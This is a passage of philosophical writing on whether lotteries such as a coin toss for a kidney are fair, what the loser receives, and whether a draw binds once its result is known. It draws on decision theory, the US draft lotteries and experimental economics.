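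The worry is that this method can rescue any principle from any counterexample. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. His preferences are circular, which decision theorists usually consider irrational. But he could say that tea when he might have had coffee is a different outcome from tea when he might have had cocoa, and then his preferences are not circular. Broome recognises that if everyone may redescribe outcomes like this, the requirements of decision theory no longer rule anything out.

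Stefánsson and Bradley also object that the outcomes differ only in that Bob had a chance in one and none in the other, so anyone who values them differently has given up the idea behind Chance Neutrality, even if the formula still holds. They think it is better to give up Chance Neutrality openly and count chances among the things people may care about. They regard this as a principled use of Broome's method, since it specifies which feature of an outcome people may add to the description.

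Stefánsson (2015), in *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism*, takes a related approach, in which the value of what happens often depends on what could have happened instead. For Bob, going without the kidney would be worth 5 if he could have won it and 0 if he could not.

These proposals are more similar than they look, because each can assign the same value of 5 in the same place. Fairness is also a more serious reason to distinguish two outcomes than the circular drinker's. But the 5 came from the judgement that the toss is better, so it isn't independent evidence for that judgement, and someone who doubts that Bob's chance was worth anything will assign 0 instead.

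### Which theories of risk favour the toss

In their later paper on fairness, Bradley and Stefánsson look for better support than a number chosen to fit Diamond's case. They ask which general views about risk and inequality would lead a planner to prefer the toss.

Suppose a planner who accepts Ex-Ante Pareto has $100 to give to Ann or Bob, and can either choose one of them directly or toss a fair coin. If an even chance of the money is as good for each of them as $50 for certain, the toss is as good as giving them both $50. If the planner also thinks that giving one person $100 and the other nothing is only as good as giving them both $40, the toss is better than choosing directly. If Ann and Bob disliked risk so much that an even chance was worth only $30 to each, choosing directly would be better. Bradley and Stefánsson prove that, when people share the same attitude to risk, the planner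 prefers the toss exactly when the planner is more averse to inequality than those people are to risk.

They find that Buchak's theory, a form of rank-dependent utility theory, has trouble meeting this condition. Suppose Ann and Bob are cautious and weight each chance by its square, so that a chance of one half counts as one quarter. The toss is then worth 25 to each of them, or 50 in total, against 100 for the direct gift. A planner who wanted only to maximise the total would avoid the toss, because it subjects two people to a risk they dislike. A planner averse enough to inequality would still toss the coin, but the theory doesn't guarantee that planners are more averse to inequality than patients are to risk. If the planner applied the theory to society as a whole, State Dominance would apply again and the toss would have no advantage.

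Some psychologists and economists use a version in which people overweight small chances and underweight large ones. A planner who did so might hold a lottery among three patients but pay to avoid one between two. It would be strange if fairness depended on the number of patients in this way.

Bradley and Stefánsson's own theory, chance-sensitive utility, does better. In this theory, the value of an outcome can depend on the lottery it came from, so chances can have diminishing marginal value. If an even chance of the kidney is worth 52.5 to each patient, the toss is worth 105 in total, while giving the kidney directly to one patient is worth 100. The toss also divides prospects more equally, so any planner who does not favour inequality will prefer it.

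These totals match those in the table of redescribed outcomes, since ½ × 100 + ½ × 5 = 52.5. But Bradley and Stefánsson have a reason for the figure independent of Diamond's case, because diminishing value also explains why people prefer known odds.

The theory can also favour unequal chances. Suppose Ann is more venturesome than Bob and gets more out of having a chance. An even chance is worth 62 to her and 51 to him, for a total of 113. If the doctor gives Ann a 60% chance, worth 74 to her, and Bob a 40% chance, worth 41 to him, the total rises to 115. A doctor who wanted to do the most good would therefore give Ann the better odds. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this kind of result and compare it with giving more resources to people who benefit more from them. They add that planners seldom know enough about people's attitudes to do this, and that doing so would encourage people to become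 less cautious. Still, Bob's claim to the kidney is as strong as Ann's, and he could fairly object to getting worse odds for being cautious. A planner who cares about equality for its own sake would give them equal chances.

### Who receives the extra five points

In the later paper, Bradley and Stefánsson go beyond their theorem and contend that having a chance is good for a person whether or not that person prefers it. They argue mainly that people's careful preferences about their own lives often match what is good for them, and that many people seem to prefer having known chances. This may be a reason to think that chances are good for those people, but it is less clear why it should apply to a patient who has thought carefully and wants only to survive.

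Even for people who do value chances, the figure of 52.5 doesn't tell us what the loser has. It is the average of two results, and several pairs of numbers give the same average:

| | Kidney after a fair chance | No kidney after a fair chance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The extra value goes to the loser | 100 | 5 | 52.5 |
| The extra value goes to the winner | 105 | 0 | 52.5 |
| They share it | 102.5 | 2.5 | 52.5 |

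The child belongs in the first row, and the climber seems to belong in the second, because she values reaching the summit when she might have failed. Experiments on known and unknown odds show at most how much people value a chance before the result, so we can't use them to determine which row Bob is in.

The extra value might also belong to neither patient. The observer who takes square roots prefers the toss because it spreads prospects more evenly, even though Bob's utility is 0 whenever he loses, with or without a fair chance. So one can agree with Diamond that the toss is better and still hold that it did nothing for the person who lost.

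We can test whether the 5 assigned to Bob's chance is a benefit to him by offering him another benefit in its place. Suppose the doctor gives Ann the kidney without a toss, and gives Bob extra pain relief that is worth 6 to him. The total is now 106, which is better than the 105 from the toss, and Bob is better off than if he had tossed and lost. But he could accept the pain relief and still complain that the doctor never gave him a chance to live. If the chance were worth 7 to him instead, he could make the same complaint after receiving pain relief worth more than 7.

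In a version of the case without Ann, Bob is the only patient, and a plane carrying a kidney has a one in two chance of reaching him in time. It arrives too late. If having had a chance is good for him in itself, he is 5 points better off than if no plane had taken off. If Bob likes taking risks, he might say he was glad to have had the chance. But most people would probably think the late plane did him no good, apart from any hope it gave him while he waited. Similarly, the child with the watch would have had nothing to be outraged about if he had been an only child and his father had kept the watch.

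## What equal treatment gives the person who loses

Bob's sister may accept that the toss did Bob no good and still ask whether the doctor treated him fairly. Philosophers who think the doctor did disagree about what Bob received. Some think the toss gave him an equal share of something. Others think it protected him from a biased choice, or that by tossing the coin the doctor acknowledged that his claim counted for as much as Ann's. Henning doubts that any of these views shows that the doctor has a duty to hold a lottery. He sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin, but he thinks the doctor may also just pick Ann or Bob.

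### Dividing a kidney by chance

If two people have equal claims to a cake, they should get half each. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager extend this idea to goods that can't be divided. If there are G units of a good and P people with equal claims to it, a fair lottery gives each person a G/P chance of one unit. With three kidneys and twelve patients, each patient gets a one in four chance. In a passage that Piller quotes, they call this "an equal division of a good that is otherwise indivisible". Broome seems to mean something similar when he writes that an equal chance gives each person "a sort of surrogate satisfaction".

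Henning objects that having a chance of a kidney is not having a kidney to some degree, or having part of one. Bob needs to be saved, and half a rescue would not meet that need. The value of 50 for his prospects doesn't answer the objection, because it represents how he ranks his options, not an amount of anything he receives. A defender of lotteries also can't simply add that Bob has a claim to an equal chance, since that is what they are trying to explain.

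Henning contrasts the kidney with a drug that comes in 100 units, each of which adds one percentage point to a patient's chance of a cure. If the doctor gives Ann and Bob 50 units each, they each have a 50% chance, and there is a 25% chance that both recover. Bob's share is his own because it works in his body whatever happens to Ann, whereas with the kidney, any chance that Bob lives is a chance that Ann dies.

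Piller agrees that a lottery does not really divide the good. Halving a cake between two people leaves no cake to distribute, but after the doctor gives Ann and Bob a 50% chance each, the whole kidney still has to go to one of them.

But Piller thinks Henning has misread Broome. On Piller's reading, the toss partly satisfies the demand to treat equal claims equally. It does not partly satisfy Bob's claim to the kidney. The doctor treats the patients in two relevant ways, by giving them chances and by giving or refusing them the kidney:

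| | Equal chances | Equal results |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor throws the kidney away | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor tosses a coin | Yes | No |
| Doctor simply gives Ann the kidney | No | No |

This account explains why the toss is fairer than choosing Ann, and less fair than wasting the kidney, without assuming that a chance benefits anyone. It is the best reply to Henning. But Broome is easy to misread as making that assumption, because he also writes of surrogate satisfaction of a person's claim.

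Henning could still ask why chances are relevant to equal treatment. Otsuka answers that they affect who gets the kidney. That is a good reason to care about chances before the toss, but it leaves Bob with very little afterwards, when he has had the same chance as Ann but not the kidney he needed to live.

Piller accepts that some unfairness remains. When children can't agree on a Sunday outing, their parents may offer to draw lots. The children may answer that they would rather stay at home than see a sibling win, and on Broome's theory their objection has some merit.

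### Keeping bad reasons out

Other philosophers care less about what the doctor hands out than about how the doctor decides. George Sher and Wasserman both defend lotteries as a way to keep bad reasons out of a choice. Peter Stone, in *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, calls this a "sanitizing effect". A lottery lets people decide without using any reasons, so a doctor who follows the coin can't act on a dislike of Bob. Stone (2009), in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, adds that this kind of fairness lies in the allocator's intentions, not in who gets the good. Bob was therefore fully protected from prejudice, even though he lost.

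A draw excludes good reasons as well as bad ones, as the reviewer of Stone's book *The Luck of the Draw* notes. Stone would use one only when the bad reasons it excludes outweigh the good ones. That condition is easy to meet here because Ann and Bob have equal claims, so there is no good reason to prefer either.

But someone first has to decide that the claims are equal, and Henning points out that prejudice can enter at that stage. A sexist doctor will probably think a woman's claim is weaker than a man's from the start, rather than judge the claims equal and then favour the man, so he won't toss a coin to decide between them.

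Henning also argues that a procedure can exclude bad reasons without giving people equal chances. In his version of an example from Kornhauser and Sager, the rescuer doesn't know when Ann and Bob were born. The rescuer rolls a 365-sided die to choose a day of the year, and saves whoever has the next birthday. If Bob's birthday falls a week after Ann's, he is saved on only seven of the 365 days, or about 2%. But the rescuer has nothing against people born in that week. If excluding bad reasons is all that matters, Bob has no complaint, and saving whoever blinks next would be just as acceptable.

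Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, accepts part of this. He thinks a biased coin can make a fair lottery, provided nobody choosing heads or tails knows which way it is biased. Henning tests this with a coin that everyone reasonably believes to be fair. Just after the toss, scientists examine the coin and find it was so heavily biased that the loser never really had a chance. Many people would feel that the loser had a complaint, even though the rescuer acted in good faith.

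### Two badly mixed draft lotteries

Something similar happened in the two American draft lotteries that Elster discusses. In 1940, according to Fienberg's *Randomization and Social Affairs* (1971), officials put 9,000 numbers into capsules, packed them in boxes of about 100 in roughly consecutive order, and emptied the boxes into a glass bowl. The bowl was too small, so they added a plastic collar. They stirred the capsules with a wooden paddle, but witnesses said it couldn't reach deep enough. No number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws, which would happen by chance less than once in 10⁴¹ attempts.

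On 1 December 1969, officials drew birthdays from a bowl for the 1970 draft. They had first put the capsules holding the dates into a box, one month at a time, and pushed each new batch into the earlier ones, so they mixed January's capsules eleven times and December's only once. Nobody stirred the capsules after moving them to the bowl, and people mostly drew from the top.

A low number meant an early call-up. *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?* (Johnson, Dawes and Conley, 2019) reports an average number of about 201 for January birthdays and 122 for December ones. Proper mixing would have put both near 183. *Nonrandom Risk* (Starr, 1997) reports that 109 of the first 183 dates drawn came from the second half of the year and 74 from the first half.

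The officer who poured the capsules into the bowl didn't know which end of the box he had poured from. If he had poured from the other end, men born early in the year might have been the unlucky ones.

If fairness only requires keeping out bad reasons, the men born in December have no complaint. The lottery did much of what Stone wants a lottery to do. Before it, local draft boards had wide latitude over whom to call, and Johnson and colleagues report that poor men and Black men were conscripted at higher rates. Although the birthdays were badly mixed, drawing them from a bowl could not single out men by wealth or race.

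The reaction suggests that people expected more. Senator Edward Kennedy wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, President Nixon "was disturbed", and officials asked statisticians how to do better. A student sought an injunction to stop the call-up until there was a truly random draw, but Stilwell's *How the Vietnam draft wasn't as random as you think* reports that a judge refused it. None of this proves that the first draw wronged anyone. The law required random selection, and once everyone knew that December's capsules tended to come out early, officials who repeated the procedure would have known whom it favoured. Even people who cared only about impartiality would therefore have wanted a better method for the next draw.

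The 1940 draft also differed from the 1969 one in that each local board shuffled its registration cards before numbering them, so a man with number 450 might just as easily have had number 150. An example from the statistician John Tukey, who helped to repair the later lottery, shows why this matters. If two people each toss a coin and go by whether the coins match, the result is fair even if one coin is two-headed, as long as the other is good. Likewise, a thorough shuffle would have given the men of 1940 equal chances even if the bowl was badly mixed, at least until the boards posted their lists of numbers. But the 1969 draw used birthdays, which nobody can shuffle, so a man born in December had worse odds from the start.

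He can complain that the officials took too little care over a draw that might send him to war, almost thirty years after newspapers had reported the same mistake, though he can't say that anyone picked on him. A man born in January could make the same complaint, although the mistake helped him. Their complaint is about how seriously the officials took them, and pointing to the odds or to the officials' lack of prejudice can't settle it.

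### Acknowledging an equal claim

If a lottery expresses respect for the claimants, as Wasserman thinks, the toss was a way of acknowledging that Bob's claim counted as much as Ann's, and he keeps that acknowledgement even though he lost. According to Lazenby's *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries* (2014), Wasserman holds that lotteries have expressive value but no fairness value.

A doctor who simply picks Ann may not be denying that Bob matters equally. Someone who asks one passer-by for the time doesn't imply that the others on the street are worth less. Henning thinks a rescuer can likewise pick one of two drowning people without implying that the other matters less, and he doubts that we would blame a lifeboat captain for having no coin to toss. He admits, though, that it is more consoling to hear that the rescuer took care to give the loser the same chance than that the rescuer chose the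 other person for no particular reason.

A hospital may also have to show the public that it has no favourites. Henning thinks a quota would do this better than a coin. If the worry is sexism, the hospital could require its doctors to save as many women as men and otherwise let them pick. But a quota protects people only from the prejudices that its designers thought of. A doctor who has to save a man next could still pass over Bob because of his accent. A coin prevents this even if nobody thought of prejudice about accents.

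Valuing a draw for what it expresses is a problem because a dishonest draw can express the same thing. Before the 1917 draft lottery, the Secretary of War promised the utmost fairness and also "all those appearances of fairness which are necessary to satisfy the country". Starr suggests that students discuss whether the 1969 draw served largely to convey a sense of fairness. If the doctor rigs the toss and nobody finds out, Bob's sister hears the same thing she would have heard after an honest toss. But a doctor who rigs the toss clearly doesn't respect Bob, so the respect must lie in what the doctor does and not in how it looks.

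Treating people equally isn't enough for respect either. Piller imagines a teacher who marks every essay by throwing dice. The students are all treated the same, but they can complain that the teacher doesn't respect their work, because some essays are better than others and the teacher could have read them. A draw is respectful only if the claims are equal and nobody can meet them all. Even then, the person running it has to make an honest effort to give everyone the same chance or to keep prejudice out. Respect may be what Bob cares about most, but it can't replace the other two accounts of a fair draw.

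### If Ann lost yesterday

We can learn more about what a losing chance is worth by asking whether it should count in the next draw. Suppose an office gives away one theatre ticket a day by lot. Ann and Bob entered yesterday, and Bob won. If they both want today's ticket, many people would say it is Ann's turn.

Huesch and Brady (2010), in *Allowing repeat winners*, asked 261 people, most of them students, to consider two consecutive $50 raffles with the same ten entrants, and whether the winner of the first should be allowed to enter the second. About 78% preferred to exclude the winner when they imagined being one of the entrants, and 75% did when they imagined ten other people.

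Before the first draw, both designs give every entrant expected winnings of $10. Each person has an 18% chance of winning once and a 1% chance of winning twice if the winner can enter again, and a 20% chance of winning once if the winner is excluded. Since everyone has equal prospects under either design, a wish for equal chances at the outset can't explain the preference.

Some respondents probably wanted to spread the prizes more evenly. When they imagined other people taking part, 71 gave fairness as a reason for excluding the winner. Only 25 did when they imagined taking part themselves, and most then mentioned something like better odds. The prizes were imaginary, so the survey is weak evidence about what people would do with real ones.

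If fairness favours Ann over Bob today, it is because he already has a ticket. What should happen is less clear if Bob drops out and Carla, who was away yesterday, takes his place. Neither woman has a ticket, but Ann has already had a chance to get one.

Lazenby thinks this counts in Carla's favour. Other things being equal, if one person has already had a chance, that is a reason to give the next one to someone else. Lazenby explains this by treating entry into a lottery as "a sort of satisfaction", even for those who lose, though this satisfaction should affect the decision only after we have made the results as fair as we can. Lazenby argues that Wasserman's view can't explain this reason, because on that view a person who had a chance and lost has received nothing.

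Wasserman could reply that Ann, unlike Carla, has received an acknowledgement. If the office gave Ann every chance and Carla none, it would treat Carla as if she didn't matter, and people who value draws as expressions of respect can object to that.

Lazenby's principle is also much less attractive when more is at stake. Suppose Ann has lost three draws for a kidney when Carla joins the list, equally ill. If each lost chance was a sort of satisfaction, Carla should now get better odds than Ann. Ann could reasonably answer that she needs a kidney as much as ever and that the earlier draws did nothing for her.

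In *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*, Le Blevennec (2023) discusses at length an example from the philosopher Gerard Vong. Two sailors, A and B, fall overboard, and the ship has only one buoy. The captain draws lots and B wins. Before the captain can throw the buoy, C and D fall in too.

Vong takes Broome's theory to imply that A, who has already had a chance and lost, is excluded from a second draw in which B, C and D have equal odds. A and B then each have an overall chance of ½ × ⅓ = ⅙, compared with ⅓ each for C and D, so the sailors who fell in later do better for no good reason. Vong would ignore the first draw and hold a new one among all four. He distinguishes a claim to a fair procedure, which a fair draw satisfies, from a claim to the benefit, which A still has after losing.

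Broome objected that this takes no account of B's win. B could win one draw after another and still drown after losing the last. He suggested giving B better odds in the second draw, and Le Blevennec defends a version in which B takes over the chance that A would have had:

| Chance in the second draw | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broome's theory, as Vong reads it | 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Vong | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
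| Le Blevennec | 0 | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |

Vong's and Le Blevennec's proposals both give each sailor a one in four chance overall, so we can't choose between them on the basis of equal overall chances. But the choice matters a great deal to A, who has a one in four chance of getting the buoy under Vong's proposal and no chance under Le Blevennec's.

Le Blevennec thinks A may want to protest but has no claim to be in the second draw, because A took part in a fair procedure with the same overall chance as everyone else. That chance is one in four only if we count from before the first draw and assume that C and D would fall in, which nobody on the ship knew. A is still in the water and needs the buoy as much as the others do. Vong seems right that A still has a claim to rescue, whatever we decide about B's win.

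### What the loser still has a claim to

Suppose that a second kidney arrives an hour after the toss, while Bob is still alive, and that nobody else needs it. The doctor must give it to him, and could not throw it away on the grounds that Bob had already had his chance. So the equal chance did not meet Bob's claim, and losing did not extinguish it. Similarly, Vong thinks that if the captain finds another buoy on board after a draw between A and B, what matters is that both survive.

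Losing can end a narrower claim. In one of Henning's examples, two people with equal claims to a car agree to toss a coin for it, and the loser is then no longer entitled to take it that afternoon. But Bob never agreed to a toss. Henning also doubts that we can treat him as having agreed just because agreeing would have been sensible. If Bob would accept a toss only because he feared that the doctor might otherwise wrong him by giving him worse odds, he would be consenting under duress.

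Le Blevennec holds, without relying on consent, that a draw concerns a particular good, named in advance. If so, losing could end A's claim to the first buoy without affecting A's claim to any other.

Bob therefore still has a claim to treatment after losing the toss. Ann's claim was no stronger, so it would be misleading to say that it outweighed his. The doctor had one kidney and used a coin to decide which of the two equal claims to meet. The doctor should regret that Bob's claim went unmet, but did not wrong him and owes him no apology. The doctor can honestly tell Bob's sister that he should have had a kidney too and that there was only one.

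It is harder to say whether Bob is also owed compensation. Saunders considers auctions in which the winner's bid goes to the loser. If two people find a casket washed up on a beach and can't agree who should have it, one can buy out the other's half, so both get something. Saunders would not use this method for school places, and objects to the rich being able to buy themselves longer lives.

Someone other than the winner can also compensate the loser. A council that allocates school places by lot could pay for extra teaching for the children who miss out. If Piller is right that a draw leaves some unfairness behind, fairness gives the council a reason to do this, because it would bring the children's results closer together. If fairness requires only impartiality or respect, an honest draw leaves no unfairness to correct, and the case for extra teaching rests on what the children need. The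 case for compensation is stronger after a draft lottery, because the men who serve carry a burden for everyone whose number wasn't drawn.

Bob's unmet claim also matters when the next kidney arrives. If nobody else needs it, he should get it. If Carla needs it just as much, the doctor should toss again at even odds. Bob's earlier loss shouldn't count against him, but it gives him no priority over Carla, because her claim is unmet too.

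## Whether a fair draw still binds once the loser is known

Ann has won the coin toss for the kidney, but the surgeons will not operate until morning. Before the toss, the doctor thought it better to toss a coin than simply to give Ann the kidney. The doctor now has the same two options. Bob argues that since nothing about the patients or the kidney has changed, tossing again must still be better.

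If the doctor agrees and Bob wins the second toss, Ann can make the same argument he did. If the doctor always gives way, the tosses will continue until the kidney is too old to use. Announcing that the fifth toss will be final doesn't help, because whoever loses it can ask why the doctor would rather hand over the kidney than toss a sixth time. And if the fifth toss is final, the first four had no effect on anyone's chances.

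The argument works only against a doctor who thinks a toss is better than a direct gift. Harsanyi thought they were equally good, so he could have told Bob that a second toss would be no improvement, but he also had no fairness reason to toss the coin the first time. People who agree with Diamond that the toss is fairer have to explain why one toss is enough.

### The mother and the treat

The economist Mark Machina gave a well-known answer in 1989. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) retells his example of a mother with two children, Ben and Abby, and one treat that she can't divide. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Abby wins the toss, but Ben points out that by his mother's own preferences she would do better to toss again. She refuses, telling him, "sorry kid, you had your chance."

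She is counting a risk that Ben has already run. If she gives Abby the treat now, Ben will have had an even chance of it and lost, whereas without a toss he would never have had a chance. Ben treats the two situations as the same, despite their different histories.

A simple score makes the difference clear. Suppose the doctor rates what happens to Ann and Bob by multiplying their chances of getting the kidney, so that equal chances score highest:

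| | Ann's chance | Bob's chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from after Ann's win: keep the result | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Counting from after Ann's win: toss again | ½ | ½ | ¼ |
| Counting from the start: keep the result | ½ | ½ | ¼ |
| Counting from the start: toss again if Ann wins | ¼ | ¾ | 3/16 |

Tossing again is better if the doctor counts only the chances that remain after Ann's win, but keeping the result is better if the doctor counts from the start, because a second toss would mean Ann has to win twice while Bob needs to win only once.

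Machina thought that people who call such a doctor inconsistent usually make a hidden assumption. *Who Are I* (2021), a paper on conflicts between a person's earlier and later preferences, describes it as the assumption that people judge what is left of a decision the same way they judged the whole at the beginning. Decision theorists call this assumption Consequentialism, which is different from the moral theory of that name. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, define it as the principle that a choice should depend only on what could still happen. Ben's mother rejects this principle when she appeals to a chance that is over.

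Bradley and Stefánsson reply to Bob that a second toss would favour him, giving him an overall chance of three-quarters and Ann one-quarter. This is right only if the doctor would have kept the result had Bob won. If the doctor would also have let Ann toss again had she lost, each has an even chance overall. But then the first toss settled nothing, and there is no more reason to respect the second toss than the first. Either way, tossing again is no fairer than keeping the result.

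In a footnote, Bradley and Stefánsson mention another reply, which they think is compatible with theirs. Once the coin has landed, the kidney belongs to Ann, so Bob no longer has a claim to it. This explains why Ann would feel robbed if the doctor tossed again, but not why the toss made the kidney hers. If a thief tosses a coin over stolen goods, the winner does not become their owner. If the kidney is Ann's, it is because the doctor was entitled to allocate it, chose a fair way of doing so and committed to following the result.

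Keeping to the first toss also stops the person in charge from using repeat tosses to help whomever they prefer. A doctor who secretly prefers Bob, and who can call for another toss whenever Ann wins, can give him a 75% chance with up to two tosses and 87.5% with up to three, even though every toss is fair. If we use lotteries to keep bad reasons out of a decision, as Stone recommends, we shouldn't let the person in charge decide afterwards whether the draw counted.

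### When the doctor wants to abandon the draw

The person running a draw, like the loser, may want to reopen it. In an example adapted from Bradley and Stefánsson, a doctor can give a kidney directly to Carla, to whom it is worth 100, or toss a coin between Ann and Bob, though the delay makes the kidney worth only 99 to the winner. A doctor who cares enough about spreading chances will prefer the toss because it gives two people a chance instead of one.

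Suppose Ann wins. The doctor can now give her a kidney worth 99 or give Carla one worth 100. Neither option involves chance any longer, so a doctor who considers only future outcomes will choose Carla. The doctor would also have chosen Carla if Bob had won.

Decision theorists distinguish three ways to deal with this. A myopic doctor tosses the coin and then ignores the result. A sophisticated doctor foresees ignoring the result and gives the kidney to Carla without tossing. A resolute doctor tosses the coin and follows the result, despite knowing that Carla would now get slightly more out of the kidney.

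The draw is a sham if the chooser is myopic, and sophistication of this kind would rule out any lottery that cost even a little to run. Bradley and Stefánsson think this is too pessimistic, because people often toss coins to treat each other fairly and usually abide by the results.

They argue that a sophisticated doctor can have a good reason to follow through. The toss benefits Ann and Bob by giving each a chance, and part of this benefit does not depend on how the coin lands. Ann and Bob would lose that part if the doctor gave the kidney to Carla after all. So the doctor can foresee that following the result will be best when the time comes, and does not have to rely on sheer determination. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls this "wise choice".

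This defence need not assume that Bob's chance is still worth something to him after he has lost, which Henning denies. A toss gives people a chance only if someone acts on the result. If the doctor would have given the kidney to Carla however the coin landed, it would be false to tell Bob's sister that he had a chance. A doctor who wants to give people a fair chance therefore has to follow the result, even if a lost chance does the loser no good.

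### What it costs to count the past

Someone who prefers a toss but refuses to count past chances will either keep tossing, or foresee that they would abandon the result and not toss at all. They could avoid this by agreeing with Harsanyi that the toss was never better than a direct gift, but then they would have to give up their preference for the toss.

Counting past chances also has a drawback. Suppose two hospitals each have one kidney and two patients like Ann and Bob. In one, a doctor tossed a coin an hour ago and Ann won. In the other, nobody has tossed a coin. The patients face the same possible futures in both hospitals, but if past chances count, one doctor should give Ann the kidney and the other should toss a coin. A doctor coming on shift can't tell what is fair without asking what happened earlier.

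Having to look at the past seems a small drawback, because we already do that to find out who made a promise or who owns a house. It is harder to say how far back to look. If Bob's earlier chance is a good answer to his demand for another toss, Harsanyi's lottery of birth might seem a good answer to his demand for any toss at all. The best response is probably that nobody held that lottery to allocate this kidney or agreed to follow its result.

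Some deny that a rational person can stick to an earlier plan after coming to prefer something else. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), for example, has a section called "Against Resolute Choice". A money pump is a series of choices in which someone follows their preferences at every step and ends up with a sure loss. Something similar could happen to a doctor who pays $10 for each toss and ignores earlier ones, since the doctor could pay repeatedly for even chances that both patients have already had.

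*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) questions whether such arguments can show that a person is irrational. They are supposed to show that people who break the rules of expected utility theory end up badly off by their own standards. But if someone values prospects in their own right, we can't judge how well they have done only by what they ended up with. For example, the doctor who remembers the first toss passes up a chance to equalise the prospects that remain, but she has kept the overall odds even, which is what she wanted.

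### If the toss only breaks a tie

In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) sides with Harsanyi. He argues that a rational arbitrator can be indifferent between tossing a coin and giving the good directly to one person, but can't prefer the toss to both direct gifts, because the toss is worth only the average of its two results. For Peitler, fairness means considering everyone equally, which doesn't require equal prospects. He cites the American Arbitration Association, which promises a fair resolution but reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases.

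Peitler thinks a coin toss appeals to us partly because it is the obvious way to break a tie and stops a biased arbitrator from choosing a favourite. People may also care about the procedure itself. Someone who wants equal treatment may be better off losing a public toss than seeing the good go straight to the other person, and the winner may enjoy the good more if the loser had a chance of it. Peitler accepts that a rational arbitrator can prefer a public toss for this reason, but suggests imagining a secret one to find out whether the toss has any further value.

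On this view, Bob's argument fails because the first toss has already done everything a toss can do. It broke the tie and kept the doctor's preferences out of the decision. If Bob cares about losing in public on equal terms with Ann, the first toss gave him that too, and a second would make the terms unequal.

A secret toss is harder to judge. Suppose the doctor tosses a coin alone, Ann wins, and the doctor ignores the result and picks Bob. If Peitler is right, nothing has gone wrong, because the toss was no better than a direct choice, but if Bradley and Stefánsson are right, the doctor has taken back a chance that Ann really had. Their view may appeal to us because we suspect that a doctor who ignores a toss preferred Bob all along. Without that suspicion, it is much less clear that the doctor has to follow a toss that nobody else knew about.

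### People who divide chances between strangers

Andreoni and colleagues tested whether people keep to a fair division of chances once they know more about the result. They ran experiments with 702 participants at the University of California, San Diego. In each task, a computer first divided ten lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya, often very unequally, and the participant then divided another ten. The family with the winning ticket received a $10 donation.

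Suppose the computer gives all ten of its tickets to family A. A participant who wants the families to have equal chances will give her own ten to family B. The experimenters then tell her that the winning ticket is one of hers and unexpectedly let her reallocate her tickets. If she does nothing, family B is certain to win. If she gives each family five, family A gets a second chance, and its overall chance becomes ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾, the same as Bob's would be if the doctor tossed again.

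In the four main versions of the experiment, with 239 participants, the most common pattern (44.3% of cases) was to equalise the overall chances at first and then switch to an even split of the participant's own tickets. In another 17.2%, the participant equalised the overall chances and made no later change, as Machina's mother would have done.

People with experience of these decisions still switched. Among those who had not previously made a decision after hearing such news, 68% of choices changed, compared with 53% to 70% in the groups that had. People were also not choosing at random between options they thought equally good. In another version, the experimenters offered to add $5 to the $10 prize if participants gave all their tickets to the family they had favoured less, and 47% refused.

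People may switch because they want the overall chances to be equal but are drawn away from that aim when they learn more, much as someone might plan to save money and then spend it. Or they may follow a simple rule, such as "treat the families equally", and apply it again to whatever is still undecided. What they wrote fits the second explanation better. Asked why they had revised their choices, some wrote "Same as before", and nobody mentioned a conflict between the two decisions.

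Andreoni and colleagues looked for stronger evidence by letting 72 people give up the opportunity to revise. These participants had already completed four rounds and could have noticed their own habits. Someone who regards switching as a lapse should want to prevent it, whereas someone following the rule should want to stay free to apply it. Participants gave up the opportunity 41% of the time, kept it 30% of the time and otherwise said they didn't care.

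Taken alone, those figures support the idea of a lapse, but the people most prone to switching rarely chose to prevent it. Those who had switched from equal overall chances to an even split at both earlier opportunities chose to keep the option to revise more than half the time, and gave it up only 17% of the time. Those who had never revised anything gave it up more than 65% of the time, perhaps to avoid having to enter their choices twice.

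In a further test, 46 people had to say in advance what should happen to their tickets if one of them turned out to be the winner. Anyone who wanted equal overall chances should have repeated their original allocation. Instead, 57% of the plans split the tickets evenly, and only 16% kept the overall chances equal. The even splits are hard to call a lapse, since people planned them before hearing any news.

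Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most of the switching comes from a simple rule that people apply consistently. This seems right, though some participants may have wanted to stop themselves from switching. When people could commit in advance, the typical rate of switching fell from 37% of decisions to 17%. It is also unclear whether people who followed the rule knew that it gave one family a three-quarters chance overall and did not mind, or had never worked that out.

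Many of these participants did what Ben wanted his mother to do. But their situation was easier than hers, because they had not announced a winner or promised to abide by a result. In most rounds, either family could still have won when the participant revised her choice. Someone who had tossed a coin in front of both families and congratulated one of them might be much less willing to toss it again.

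Andreoni and colleagues think the same habit affects public policy. A government might give everyone a fair chance to buy health insurance while they are well. Some people decline and then fall ill, and voters who were content with this arrangement may now want insurers to offer those people affordable cover. If people expect this, fewer of them will buy insurance while they are healthy. Those who declined differ from Bob because they could have bought insurance, but in both cases people want to reopen a fair arrangement because they have seen who lost.

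### What losers put up with

The participants in San Diego were dividing chances between other people, but the players in *Fair Procedures* (Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels, 2005) could accept or reject results that affected themselves. In one of the games, both players did better if they agreed, but each preferred a different agreement. A player could propose a lottery that gave them both the same odds. Bolton and colleagues found that the pattern of acceptance and rejection was similar whether the even-handed option was a lottery or a fixed division.

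In another game, a random draw selected the offer. Players were more willing to accept an unequal split if the draw was unbiased than if it was biased. If Bob gets $2 and Ann gets $8, for example, he is more likely to accept the split if he had an equal chance of getting the $8 than if the draw was likely to favour Ann.

Both results come from a draw, so Bob can't be reacting to a person who chose to offer him so little. (In bargaining experiments, rejection rates also depend on whether a person chose the offer or a random device generated it.) Players like Bob care how likely a result was even after they know what it is, so they do not accept Chance Neutrality.

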